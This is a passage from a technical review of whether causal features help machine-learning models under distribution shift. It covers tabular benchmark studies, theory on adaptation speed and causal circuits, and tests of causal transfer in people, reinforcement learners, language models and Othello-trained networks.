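Nastl and Hardt tested whether knowing the causes of an outcome helps predict it in a new environment. For 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks on real datasets, 14 of them from the tabular benchmark of Gardner and colleagues, they selected by hand the columns that probably cause each outcome. They then compared models trained on only those columns with models trained on all the columns. If causal relations are the stable ones, a model that uses only causes should at least lose less accuracy when the environment changes.

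### Sorting the columns

The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and their environments are groups such as regions, schools or types of insurance. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and a medical practitioner, and used these rules:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it.
- The arguably causal set contains all of these, plus features where causation may run both ways and features that plausibly but not certainly affect the outcome.
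- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly an effect of the outcome, and it is hard to argue the reverse.

In the diabetes task, a model predicts whether a respondent to an American health survey has a diabetes diagnosis. The source contains white respondents, and the target contains everyone else. Only 4 of the 25 columns are classed as causal: education, sex, marital status and whether the person has smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Obesity is left out of this set because insulin treatment can cause weight gain, so causation may run both ways. The arguably causal set has 17 columns, which include those four plus body weight, diet, exercise, alcohol, income and similar items. Six columns are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease. The remaining two columns are the state and the year.

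A model limited to the four causal columns cannot distinguish a thin teacher from an obese one. Even the larger set omits age and family history, two well-known risk factors, because neither is among the 25 columns. The data therefore do not meet the condition that they include all the direct causes.

The sets vary a lot in size between tasks. The last column below shows how many percentage points accuracy drops from source to target when one always predicts the more common outcome.

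| Task | Source → target | All columns | Arguably causal | Causal | Loss from a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | white → other respondents | 25 | 17 | 4 | 4.70 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | eight other US regions → New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 7.71 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | other insurance → Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 3.85 |
| Sepsis | up to 47 hours in intensive care → longer | 40 | 39 | 5 | 6.40 |

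In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, the five causal columns are age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. No doctor would predict death from these without a heart rate or a blood test, so a poor result for this set is weak evidence about the value of causal knowledge. The set of 1,445 columns is a fairer test because it includes the vital signs that an intensive-care practitioner identified as important. In the sepsis task, the same comparison is of little use because the arguably causal set leaves out only one column.

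### The results

For each set of columns, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network and various methods designed for robustness. They tried 50 settings of each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out source data. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and another 468,000 for further checks.

Apart from differences within the error bars, using all columns gave the highest accuracy in both source and target in all 16 tasks, and the arguably causal set always did at least as well as the causal set.

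The size of the advantage differs between tasks. For income, the plotted accuracies in New England range from roughly 60% to roughly 80%. For diabetes, every set of columns gives about 87% or 88% accuracy in the source and about 83% in the target, a drop of about 4 to 5 points, and predicting that nobody has diabetes gives about the same results. The diabetes task therefore barely distinguishes the sets, causal or not. Nastl and Hardt report that their findings also hold for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome, but for diabetes balanced accuracy stays close to the 50% that a constant guess would get.

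The shift gap was significantly smaller with all columns than with only causal ones in 7 of the 16 tasks. Causal columns had the smaller gap only for deaths in hospital, where the model did so by predicting that everyone would survive. Part of the apparent instability of the causal predictors is a lack of information. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal columns did little more than predict the more common outcome. The gap of such a model equals the change in how common that outcome is, so it doesn't show whether the causal relations held. For income, a constant guess loses 7.7 points, compared with 1.25 for the well-tuned standard model of Gardner and colleagues.

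The gap with all columns was statistically indistinguishable from the gap with the larger set in 15 of 16 tasks. Leaving out known effects and unrelated columns did not make the models noticeably more stable.

Five tasks had anti-causal columns. On their own, these columns predicted no better than a constant guess in the source, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target. Yet adding them to the causal columns raised target accuracy in all five. One possible reason, using diabetes as an example, is that high blood pressure is too common to raise anyone's estimated chance of the disease above 50% alone, but it can do so for someone whose other columns already suggest a high risk.

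Nastl and Hardt tested five methods that search for causal structure, including invariant risk minimisation, on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None outperformed standard models that used the arguably causal columns. Their accuracy usually fell between that of standard models using the two hand-picked sets of columns. This could mean that the methods had found something like the causal features, or only that they predicted poorly.

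Invariant causal prediction, which tests every set of input columns for a stable relation to the outcome, failed more informatively. It could run on six tasks, and in four of them, including income, it rejected every set because none had the same relation to the outcome in all the training environments. With 121,154 records for income, the test can detect very small differences, so the rejection does not show that the relations changed much. In the voting task it found no causes. For unemployment it selected two columns as causes, but one of them, whether the person worked last week, is plainly an effect of being unemployed.

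As a further check, Nastl and Hardt compared the full set of columns with 500 random subsets for each of 14 tasks. Some subsets predicted better than the full set in only one task, predicting whether pupils at a new school would answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill being tested, such as rounding, even though it is one of the clearest causes in the study. The mix of skills differs strongly between the source and target schools, so this looks like the difficulty described earlier, in which a relation is the same everywhere but the source has too few of the cases needed to predict well in the target.

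### Were the causal columns stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the columns labelled causal were often the unstable ones. They re-examined plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each column's relation to the outcome changes from source to target (concept shift). They chose three tasks in which causal predictors had done much worse than models using every column. In the income task, race and place of birth, both labelled causal, showed large concept shift. So did age, vision difficulty and cognitive difficulty in the task of predicting who has public health insurance. Many columns not labelled causal showed very little. A model that uses every column benefits from those stable columns, so its better performance is unsurprising. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels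 are wrong or unmeasured variables affect both the causes and the outcome.

Neither explanation is necessary, though, because the plots treat one column at a time. Under the theory, the outcome has a stable relation to all its direct causes together, but not necessarily to each cause alone. Suppose that in every region, 60% of immigrants with a degree and 20% of those without one have a high income. If half of immigrants have degrees in the source and three quarters do in New England, then 40% of immigrants have a high income in the source and 50% do in New England. The relation between birthplace and income has shifted even though the causal mechanism is the same and education is in the data.

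The health insurance task has a different problem. Its source contains only people without a disability, and its target contains only people with one. In that survey, vision and cognitive difficulties count as disabilities, so nobody in the source has them, and a model trained on the source cannot learn how they affect insurance.

The rejections by invariant causal prediction support Machlanski and colleagues better than the plots do, because that procedure tests whole sets of columns.

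They also ran a synthetic experiment with the equation

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is a cause and r is a list of columns they call non-causal. In training s is 1. When s was also 1 in the test, the model with all columns won, and when s was −1, the model that used only x won.

The experiment shows that reversing a relation can reverse the ranking, but this result does not depend on which columns are causes. If the equation is read as a rule for producing y, then r is also a cause of y, and swapping the labels would not change the result. The experiment shows that dropping an unstable input helps, which both sides already accept.

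The reply, a short symposium paper, does not test its main point on real data. Machlanski and colleagues did not retrain any model without the shifted columns, identify a hidden variable in any of the 16 tasks, or produce a real dataset on which causal features predict better. They do mention other reasons causes may predict badly, such as noisy measurement.

### Hidden common causes

*When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes both the good record of ordinary training and the benefit of non-causal columns to hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. When the distribution of that variable changes, so does the relation between a genuine cause and the outcome.

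A small example reproduces the whole pattern. Suppose family background U affects both schooling X and income Y, and nobody records it. A third column W, such as the type of health insurance, reflects family background but has no effect on income:

X = U + noise, W = U + noise, Y = X + U + noise

U and the three noises are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. In the target environment the mean of U is 3, and nothing else changes. The mean squared errors are:

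| Predictor of income | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| True causal coefficient, X | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| Least squares on the cause, 1.5X | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Least squares on both columns, 1.33X + 0.33W | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The mechanism that produces income is the same in both environments, and schooling is a cause of income. Yet adding W, a non-causal column, improves predictions in the source, improves them more in the target, and reduces the accuracy lost between the two, because W carries information about U. The true causal coefficient predicts worst in both environments, though it would be the safest choice if the data included every cause.

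In Nastl and Hardt's income task, removing either marital status or employer health insurance lowered accuracy in the target. They had classed both as non-causal, and suggest that such columns reflect a person's economic and social circumstances. This is consistent with the example but does not prove that hidden background caused the shift. The benefit also depends on W remaining a good proxy. If only the insurance column shifted, and by more than about 1.2, schooling alone would predict better.

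Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, the slides for a conference talk on this research, repeat the comparison of causal, arguably causal and all columns. These are the accuracies in source and target, in percent:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 81.2 → 69.9 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 85.2 → 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 → 69.7 | 81.9 → 73.8 | 83.6 → 73.3 |
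| Group DRO | 80.9 → 69.6 | 83.8 → 73.5 | 78.4 → 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.9 → 61.2 | 68.2 → 63.0 | 71.2 → 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation (penalises differences in error between environments) | 54.4 → 56.6 | 62.3 → 63.5 | 59.7 → 63.1 |

The narrow causal set has the lowest target accuracy with every method, as in the original study. With boosted trees it also has the largest shift gap, at 11.3 points compared with about 8 for the other two sets. But the arguably causal set has higher target accuracy than the set of all columns with three of the five methods, by up to 1.2 points. The slides give no error bars, so differences this small may be due to chance. The results suggest that most of the disadvantage of causal features came from choosing too few of them.

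### When a benchmark can detect unstable features

The equation from the synthetic experiment also shows how much a relation must change before relying on it does harm. Assume that r is independent of x with mean zero, that there is plenty of training data and that the noise has variance 1. Let V be the variance of b·r. The model with all columns has learned that s is 1, so its mean squared error in the target is

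1 + (s − 1)²V

and the error of the model that uses only x is

1 + s²V

The first is smaller whenever s is above ½, whatever V is. The ranking therefore changes if the relation loses more than half its strength, even if it does not reverse.

If the unstable relations in a benchmark keep more than half their strength in the target, models that rely on them will outperform models that don't in both environments. Source and target accuracy will then rise together, and the scores won't show which models rely on unstable relations. A dataset can reveal that a model depends on an unstable feature only if the feature's relation to the outcome changes enough to make that model less accurate than models that don't use the feature. Machlanski and colleagues refer to a condition of this type, the reversal of a spurious correlation, which Olawale Salaudeen and co-authors discussed in a 2024 workshop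 paper on whether such datasets can test causal learning.

Most of the 16 tasks come from the benchmark of Gardner and colleagues, where source and target accuracy did rise together. All the tasks in that benchmark show a significant loss of accuracy, but as the constant guesses show, accuracy can fall simply because the outcome has become more or less common. Choosing tasks with a loss of accuracy therefore does not ensure that the relations between features and outcome weaken in them. The 16 tasks are probably a poor test of whether causal features protect against such weakening.

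Nastl and Hardt can reasonably reply that they did not design the shifts. If relations in surveys and hospital records rarely lose half their strength, protecting against such weakening is rarely worth the resulting loss of accuracy. In their simulations, even a strong shift favoured causal features only if it affected the anti-causal features alone. Shifts in the outcome, its causes or hidden common causes all favoured using all the features.

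### What the theory recommends

Besides using only causes or all columns, a model can use an invariant set that includes some effects of the outcome. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) note that someone who knows the causal graph and which mechanisms shifted, with no hidden common causes, should not restrict a model to causes. The best invariant set then contains every column except those effects of the outcome whose own mechanisms shifted and anything downstream of them. The paper also gives two reasons why invariant predictors often do worse than ordinarily trained models. The source data usually do not reveal which features are invariant, and even the right features may predict weakly in the particular target environment.

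Their example is skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The rule drops a symptom whose appearance depends on skin tone but keeps one that appears the same way in both populations. In the diabetes task, this rule would keep high blood pressure and cholesterol unless their relation to diabetes differed between the groups. Nastl and Hardt tested the simpler rule of using only causes. They found that anti-causal columns helped in all five tasks, which agrees with the fuller theory.

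### What is in dispute, and what would settle it

Both sides accept that the minimax result holds under its assumptions, and Nastl and Hardt write that their findings do not contradict the theorems. Both sides also agree that these assumptions, such as that the data record every direct cause, probably fail in the 16 tasks. They disagree about whether the assumptions hold in enough other data to matter. Nastl and Hardt put the burden of proof on those who recommend causal methods, and compare their results with what social scientists already expect. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

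They also offer a simple reason why using all the features works so well. If environments differ only by covariate shift, and every combination of feature values occurs in all of them, the most accurate classifier in one environment is the most accurate in all. Small departures from covariate shift may not matter, since a classifier's decision changes only if a probability crosses 50%. Adding features may also make the covariate shift assumption more plausible, as adding W did in the income example.

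Nastl and Hardt name two medical problems where causal methods might do better. One is predicting which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that hospitals can treat low-risk patients at home. Patients with asthma had a low death rate in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would rate them as low-risk, and hospitals that relied on it would send them home without that care. Using only causal features would not prevent this mistake, because asthma is itself a cause of death from pneumonia. The data must also record the treatment, so that a model can separate its effect from that of asthma.

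The other problem is predicting deaths from several years of a hospital's records. In 2008 the hospital changed its record system, and models trained on the raw entries from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate. Models stayed fairly accurate if experts had first grouped the different entries for the same bodily measurement. This real shift was large enough to show a difference between the approaches. But grouping entries corrects for a change in how staff record a measurement, so its success is weak evidence for choosing features by their causal role.

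To settle the dispute, a dataset would need to record nearly all the strong causes of an outcome, including treatments, and several of its effects. It would also need to cover many target environments chosen without looking at results, including some where relations fall below half their original strength. Before seeing any target outcomes, researchers would have to label the causes and say which mechanisms they expect to shift. They could then compare three models in each environment: one with only the causes, one that also includes the effects they expect to be stable, and one with every variable. From how often the last model loses, and by how much, they could judge how often causal knowledge is worth the effort of acquiring it.

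## Does causal structure reduce the data needed in a new environment?

The models in the last section had no training data from the target. A hospital that adopts a model can usually label some of its own cases, and with enough of them it could ignore the source and train a new model from scratch. One can work out how many cases it needs from the transfer exponents described earlier, without reference to mechanisms. Researchers who start from causal structure expect that structure to greatly reduce the number, because if only one mechanism changed, a learner should have to re-estimate only that one.

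### Nine numbers or ninety-nine

Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, make the argument with two variables, where A causes B. Suppose each takes 10 values. Their joint distribution has 100 probabilities that add up to 1, so it has 99 free parameters. One can store them in two ways:

- The causal factorisation is P(A) × P(B | A). P(A) has 9 free parameters, and P(B | A) has 9 for each of the 10 values of A, or 90.
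- The reverse factorisation is P(B) × P(A | B), which also has 9 + 90.

If A causes B, a model can factorise their joint distribution causally, as P(A) × P(B | A), or in reverse, as P(B) × P(A | B). Either can represent any joint distribution, so both fit the source environment equally well. They differ in how much must be relearned when only P(A) changes. For example, A is the weather, B is what people carry, and the target environment is rainier but people respond to rain in the same way. If A and B each take 10 values, the causal factorisation needs new values for the 9 parameters of P(A). The reverse factorisation may need new values for all 99 of its parameters, because P(B) changes too, and P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B) depends on both P(A) and P(B). The number of examples needed to learn a model grows roughly in proportion to its free parameters, so the causal factorisation should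 need about an eleventh of the data.

Bengio and colleagues simulated this case 10,000 times. They trained both models on plenty of source data, changed P(A) at random, and then updated the models one target example at a time. The causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples and eventually closed, since both models can represent the target.

The count of 99 can overstate how much data the reverse factorisation needs. All 99 new values follow from the 9 new values of P(A) and the unchanged P(B | A), so someone who knew that P(B | A) had stayed the same could estimate P(A) and calculate the rest. Knowing what did not change reduces the data needed, and the causal factorisation helps because it stores the unchanged part separately.

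### Speed of adaptation as a sign of causal direction

Source data alone cannot show whether A causes B or B causes A. Bengio and colleagues propose to find out by letting a model of each direction adapt to a changed distribution and seeing which adapts faster. After each short run of new examples, their method shifts weight towards the model that predicted them better. Nobody has to specify what changed, but the method assumes that a shift alters only one or a few mechanisms (the sparse-change assumption).

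Bengio was also an author of the paper that found the weakness in this idea. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that the usual guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model one example at a time, don't depend on how many parameters must change. They depend on how far the parameters must move. If δ is the squared distance between the old and new parameters, then with the best step size their bound on the expected error after T examples is

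2 × √(δ/T)

The number of examples that guarantees a given error is therefore proportional to δ. When only the cause changes and each variable has K values, δ is at least K times as large for the reverse model as for the causal model. With 10 values, this is a factor of at least 10, close to the factor of 11 found by counting parameters.

When the effect's mechanism changes, the two arguments can lead to different conclusions. In the earlier two-worlds example, X is a fair coin flip and Y matches it 80% of the time. Suppose X causes Y. The table shows the sum of the squared changes in log-odds required for each model. This sum is proportional to δ.

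| What changes | Causal model | Reverse model |
|---|---|---|
| X is now 1 in 90% of cases | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| Y is now 1 in 90% of cases, whatever X is | 13.5 | 8.7 |

In the second row, two parameters change in the causal model and three in the reverse model, yet the reverse model's parameters have a shorter distance to move overall. The causal model stores the frequency of Y separately for each value of X, so it has to learn the new frequency twice. The reverse model learns it once, but also has to learn that X no longer depends on Y. If X has K values, the causal model has to learn the new distribution of Y K times.

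Le Priol and colleagues prove that, after such a change, the causal model is closer only if the new distribution of Y lies within a certain distance of a point that depends on the old distributions. In simulations with 20 values per variable, the causal model adapted faster when the cause changed, and the reverse model adapted faster when the effect changed. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it adapted faster on average over an equal mix of the two changes.

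That average depends on the method used to generate the source distributions. The simulations used Bengio and colleagues' method, which tends to spread the effect more evenly over its values than the cause, so the causal direction is visible without any shift. With distributions that lack this asymmetry, the causal model led only slightly when the cause changed, and neither model led consistently when the effect changed. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) finds the same reversal on synthetic data, handwritten digits and census records: the causal model is ahead when the cause shifts and behind when the effect shifts.

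Adaptation speed is therefore an unreliable sign of causal direction unless we know which variable's mechanism changed, and someone who knows that may already know the direction. Adaptation speed is also slow to measure, so *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) proposes inferring the direction from each model's loss on new data.

Counting the distributions that changed is a better way to find the causal direction than timing. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that if X causes Y and either P(X) or P(Y | X) changes, then P(Y) and P(X | Y) both change, barring numerical coincidences. In the second row of the table, only P(Y | X) changes in the causal factorisation, but both parts of the reverse factorisation change, so counting gives the right direction where speed gives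 the wrong one. If P(X) and P(Y | X) both change, each factorisation has two changed parts and counting cannot identify the direction.

For larger graphs, Perry and colleagues count how many mechanisms change between each pair of environments under each candidate graph, then choose the graph with the fewest changes. They compare pairs because nearly every mechanism will have changed at least once across many environments. The method needs enough data from each environment to show whether a distribution changed, and it assumes that no hidden variable affects two measured variables within an environment. It is thus more useful for finding the graph from several large sources than for adapting to a target environment with twenty cases.

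### What earlier environments rule out

The cases so far assume that each mechanism either stays the same or can change in any way. *When is Transfer Learning Possible?* (Phan, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) allows for cases in between. It describes a world as a causal model in which each parameter has a restricted set of possible values, and an environment as one choice from each set. The learner doesn't know all the sets, but the values it estimated in earlier environments are evidence about them. Transfer is possible if the restrictions reduce how much the learner has to learn to make the prediction in a new environment.

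In one example, three inputs affect two hidden variables through fixed weights, (1, 2, 3) for one and (4, 5, 6) for the other. The hidden variables affect the outcome through weights that differ between environments. All three coefficients of a linear predictor of the outcome may therefore change, but they are always a weighted sum of the two fixed sets of weights, so the middle coefficient is always the average of the other two. Accurate estimates from two environments are usually enough to reveal this rule, and after that each new environment requires estimating two coefficients instead of three. Because no coefficient is stable, a search for invariant relations would miss the rule.

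A second example shows that sparse change is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. A pair of numbers passes through a chain of 100 linear steps, each of which outputs a new pair. The learner sees only the first and last pairs and uses a linear predictor with four coefficients.

- Suppose 98 steps stay the same and only the first and last change. Those two can still combine to give any four coefficients, so earlier environments may rule out nothing.
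- Suppose instead that only the first step stays the same and the other 99 change. The number of coefficients to learn can fall from four to two. This happens if, for example, the first step passes on only the sum of the two inputs, because the output then depends on the inputs only through that sum.

The first case fails because the intermediate pairs are hidden. If the learner could observe them, it could keep the 98 old steps and re-estimate only two. The parameter-counting argument therefore holds only if the relevant variables are measured, which was true of A and B but is often false in practice.

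Phan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a harder version of the coloured digits. The digit agrees with the label 10% of the time in the first environment and always in the second, while colour agrees 20% of the time in the first and 40% in the second. Neither is a stable guide to the label, so a classifier trained in the first environment did badly in the second. Phan and colleagues assume that a digit and a colour produce an image in the same way in both environments, and from this they derive a two-layer network with 47,100 parameters. Of these, 47,040 are first-layer weights that depend only on how the image is produced, so only the other 60 need to be learned in the second environment.

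Researchers trained a network in one environment, kept the first layer's weights, and retrained the rest on up to 5,000 images from a second environment. This gave better accuracy than training a new network or following the common practice of freezing the whole first layer. That layer also contains 20 constants that depend on how common each combination of digit and colour is, and these frequencies had changed in the second environment. Freezing the constants therefore leaves an error that more data from the second environment will not remove.

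### Building a predictor from old parts

Selection diagrams compare each variable's mechanism in the source with the same variable's mechanism in the target. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, also allow a mechanism to reappear in a different place. In their first example, X₁, X₂, X₃ and Y are digits. Y is X₁ − X₂ in the source and X₃ − X₂ in the target, both modulo 10 (so −1 becomes 9), with random noise that leaves the result unchanged 91% of the time. The distribution of Y given any subset of the inputs differs between the two environments, so no invariant predictor exists. A learner can still estimate "first input minus second input" from the source and apply it to X₃ and X₂ without any target examples.

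Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call such a reusable mechanism a module, and a chain of modules a circuit. In an earlier version of their paper, the source contains only noisy doubling and noisy addition, while the target's last digit is 13 times the first, modulo 10. No source mechanism multiplies by 13, but three doublings and two additions can. Doubling v three times gives 2v, 4v and 8v, adding v to 4v gives 5v, and adding 5v to 8v gives 13v. Because the modules are noisy, each gives a probability for every possible output. The predictor multiplies these probabilities along the chain and sums over the unobserved intermediate values.

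To build a circuit without target examples, one needs the causal graphs of both environments and a list of which target steps share a mechanism with which source steps. The first algorithm, circuit-TR, pools the data for each shared mechanism, learns it, and connects the modules as the target's graph prescribes. Suppose the target has m steps to learn, of which k have a match in the source. With N source examples and n target examples, the excess error is at most about

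k × C/N + (m − k) × C/n

where C is the size of the largest table a module needs, for example 1,000 entries for two digits in and one out. (The formula leaves out constants that depend on how rare the rarest combination of values is.) If every step has a match, the second term vanishes and a large source is enough. A single step without a match brings back a term that only target data can reduce.

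The second algorithm, circuit-AD, replaces the causal knowledge with a few target examples. It builds a predictor for every possible graph and every possible list of matches, using the source data and half the target examples, and chooses the one that does best on the other half. In the subtraction example there are at most 98 candidates. Choosing among them takes few examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a circuit of T variables, the search adds an error of about

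√(T³ log T / n)

Adaptation is therefore fast only if the circuit has fewer than about ∛n variables, where n is the number of target examples. For 1,000 examples, that limit is about 10. The number of variables needed depends on which modules the source provides. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim consider a target that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For a range of 1,000 numbers, a circuit built from maximum, minimum and subtraction has about 3,000 variables, and the search needs about as many examples as learning from the target alone. If the source also contains the remainder after division, about 30 variables are enough, which reduces T³, the cube of the number of variables, by a factor of a million.

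### How few examples were enough

All the experiments use simulated data in which every variable can take ten values. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim compare circuit-AD with training on target data alone and with circuit-TR, which has the true graphs and matches.

| Target | Examples until circuit-AD matched circuit-TR |
|---|---|
| All steps in the source, intermediate values visible in the target data | about 5 |
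| All steps in the source, only the final answer visible | about 15 |
| Greatest common divisor, intermediate values visible | about 20 |

In a fourth test, the target's last step was a multiplication that the source did not contain. Circuit-AD did about as well as training on the target alone, so searching for reusable parts did no harm. A model trained on pooled source and target data did much worse, typically assigning the correct answer a seventh to a third of the probability that the target-only model did.

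For the greatest common divisor, the model trained on the target alone still typically gave the correct answer about 12% less probability than circuit-TR did after 1,000 examples. Circuit-AD was within 2% of circuit-TR.

These are large savings, but circuit-AD is practical only for small problems because the number of graphs and matches grows very rapidly with circuit size. The version meant for larger problems uses a neural network to learn the modules and connections by gradient descent. On the greatest common divisor, it did no better than target-only training when examples were very scarce, which is when savings would matter most. By 1,000 examples, it had closed about half the gap. The theory also assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the observed ones.

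### What the savings require

The parameter count and the circuits both require that most of the relevant mechanisms are unchanged or have a match in the source, and that the learner knows or can find out which ones those are. The first requirement is probably harder to meet. If 2 of 20 measured mechanisms changed, there are only 190 possible pairs, and a modest number of examples can usually rule out most of them if the changes are large. If 15 changed, the learner would still have to re-estimate all 15, even if it knew exactly which ones they were. Not knowing which mechanisms changed does limit how much information can be transported, as the earlier calculation of the ceiling showed, and small changes are hard to detect with few examples.

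Nobody in this group of papers has measured the savings where the shift arose outside the researchers' control. A good test would use changes whose location is on record, for example when a laboratory replaces a machine, a clinic adopts a new rule for ordering tests, or a hospital starts to admit a different kind of patient. As in the test proposed in the last section, researchers would commit to the causal graph and the changed mechanisms in advance. They would then give each of these learners 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 new cases:

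- one that re-estimates only the named mechanisms;
- one that has the graph but must work out from the new cases what changed;
- one with a graph of the same size whose arrows point the wrong way;
- an ordinary model trained on the old data and then updated on the new cases;
- a model trained on the new cases alone.

A test should compare how many cases each learner needs to reach the same error. It should include changes to the mechanisms of effects, where Le Priol and colleagues found that the causal model can be slower to adapt. It also needs a control that re-estimates an equally large set of mechanisms chosen at random. Updating few parameters helps when data are scarce, whatever those parameters represent, so if the random sets did as well as those chosen using causal knowledge, that knowledge would not explain the savings in data.

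## Do trained models carry causal structure into new environments?

The circuits in the last section reuse old mechanisms because their designers built them to. A large language model, a network trained to predict text, has no parts designed for such reuse. When it does well in a new environment, most tests cannot show whether it reused causal structure, relied on surface patterns that happened to hold there too, or quickly learned the new rules from scratch.

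### Levers and a door

Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018), in *Human Causal Transfer*, put people in a virtual room with seven levers and a locked door. In the harder rooms, four grey levers work and three white ones never move, though nobody tells the player this. Each attempt allows two moves on levers and one push on the door, and then the room resets. The player has 30 attempts to find all three solutions. Each room has one of two structures:

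- In a common-cause room, one lever frees the other three, and any of those unlocks the door. Every solution starts with the same lever.
- In a common-effect room, any of three levers frees the fourth, and only the fourth unlocks the door. Every solution ends with the same lever.

Four groups of 40 students worked through six easier rooms with three working levers, then one harder room. The levers changed position from room to room. In the final room, two groups had the structure they had practised, and the other two had the other structure. With either structure, students who had practised it needed fewer attempts. Everyone had the same amount of practice, so practising the same structure must have helped.

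Edmonds and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error. It got 300 attempts per room and went through the practice rooms 100 times. In common-cause rooms, about 30% of its attempts succeeded, whichever structure it had practised. In common-effect rooms, 42% succeeded after practice on the same structure and 16% after practice on the other. They concluded that the program had formed no useful abstraction, although the common-effect result looks like some transfer, partly because the program got worse with training in a separate series of four-lever rooms.

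A follow-up, *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Ma and colleagues, 2019), gave six reinforcement learners 700 attempts per room. Practice helped only one of them, and only in common-cause rooms. In every other case it made the results worse. A Bayesian program performed much more like the students, with only 30 attempts and one visit to each room. But its designers had supplied both structures as candidates, so it only had to work out which one applied.

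### Four language models on the same task

Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Before Generalizing*, gave the four-lever rooms to GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. In the main version, the models read a text description of the levers and of what each move changed. In the transfer condition, the prompt also listed all three solutions to an earlier room with the same structure but a different arrangement of levers. Each model had 30 runs per structure. The table shows the average number of attempts, with the 2018 students for comparison:

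| | Without earlier experience | With earlier experience | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +10.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | −17.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10.5% |

Only the changes for people and Gemini were statistically significant. People found their first solution in 4.99 attempts after practice, compared with 8.97 without it, while no model found its first solution significantly faster. After practice, Gemini needed 1.13 attempts to find its second solution instead of 3.30, and DeepSeek needed 5.57 instead of 7.52. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot use a known structure until they have found one solution in the new room, and they call this a fundamental limitation.

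Their results support a weaker conclusion, because knowing the structure hardly helps with the first solution. Suppose a player knows which four levers work, but not the structure, and pushes one of them. If it moves, the player starts each later attempt with it and tries a different lever second each time. If it doesn't move, the player uses the second move to test another lever. Once a lever moves, the player follows it with one that did not. This strategy finds the first solution in two attempts on average in both kinds of room, and knowing the structure would not improve on that. The structure helps afterwards, when the player has to decide whether to keep the first lever or the last. Gemini took 1.13 attempts to find the second solution, close to the minimum of 1.

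People's faster start may therefore come mostly from practice. They had worked through six rooms and could have learned that white levers never move, while the models had only read three solutions. The 2018 study controlled for practice by training some groups on the other structure. Xiang and colleagues did not, so some of Gemini's gain could come from seeing worked examples, whatever their structure.

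Xiang and colleagues also point out that the models handled the two structures differently. GPT-5.2 found all the solutions in every common-cause run but in only 66.7% of common-effect runs. Claude did better in common-effect rooms, at 86.7% compared with 67.7% in common-cause rooms. They take this as evidence against the models having an abstract grasp of causal structure, and say that people show no such difference. But Edmonds and colleagues had found that people needed more attempts in common-effect rooms, with a clear difference in the final room.

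The effect of pictures is better evidence that surface details matter. GPT-5.2 averaged 15.8 attempts with text alone and 24.1 when it also received images of the room, although the text already contained everything it needed.

### Looking for the rules inside a network

Other researchers train a network on the behaviour of a system with known rules, then check whether it has learned the rules. Early studies used Othello, a two-player board game. The networks were trained only on lists of moves, and the moves they predicted were mostly legal. Researchers could recover the board position from a network's internal activity using simple models called probes, although the results depended on whether the probes labelled pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use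 it.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a network uses the board position. They give each position a random label of 0 or 1, then train the network further on a small sample of games with these labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards.

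Vafa and colleagues scored both properties from 0 to 1. After learning to predict Othello moves, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.703 on the first property and 0.624 on the second. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 and 0.843. Training improved four other types of network on the first measure but made them worse on the second. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike.

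Networks that scored better on these measures also learned new tasks more easily when the tasks depended on other facts about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

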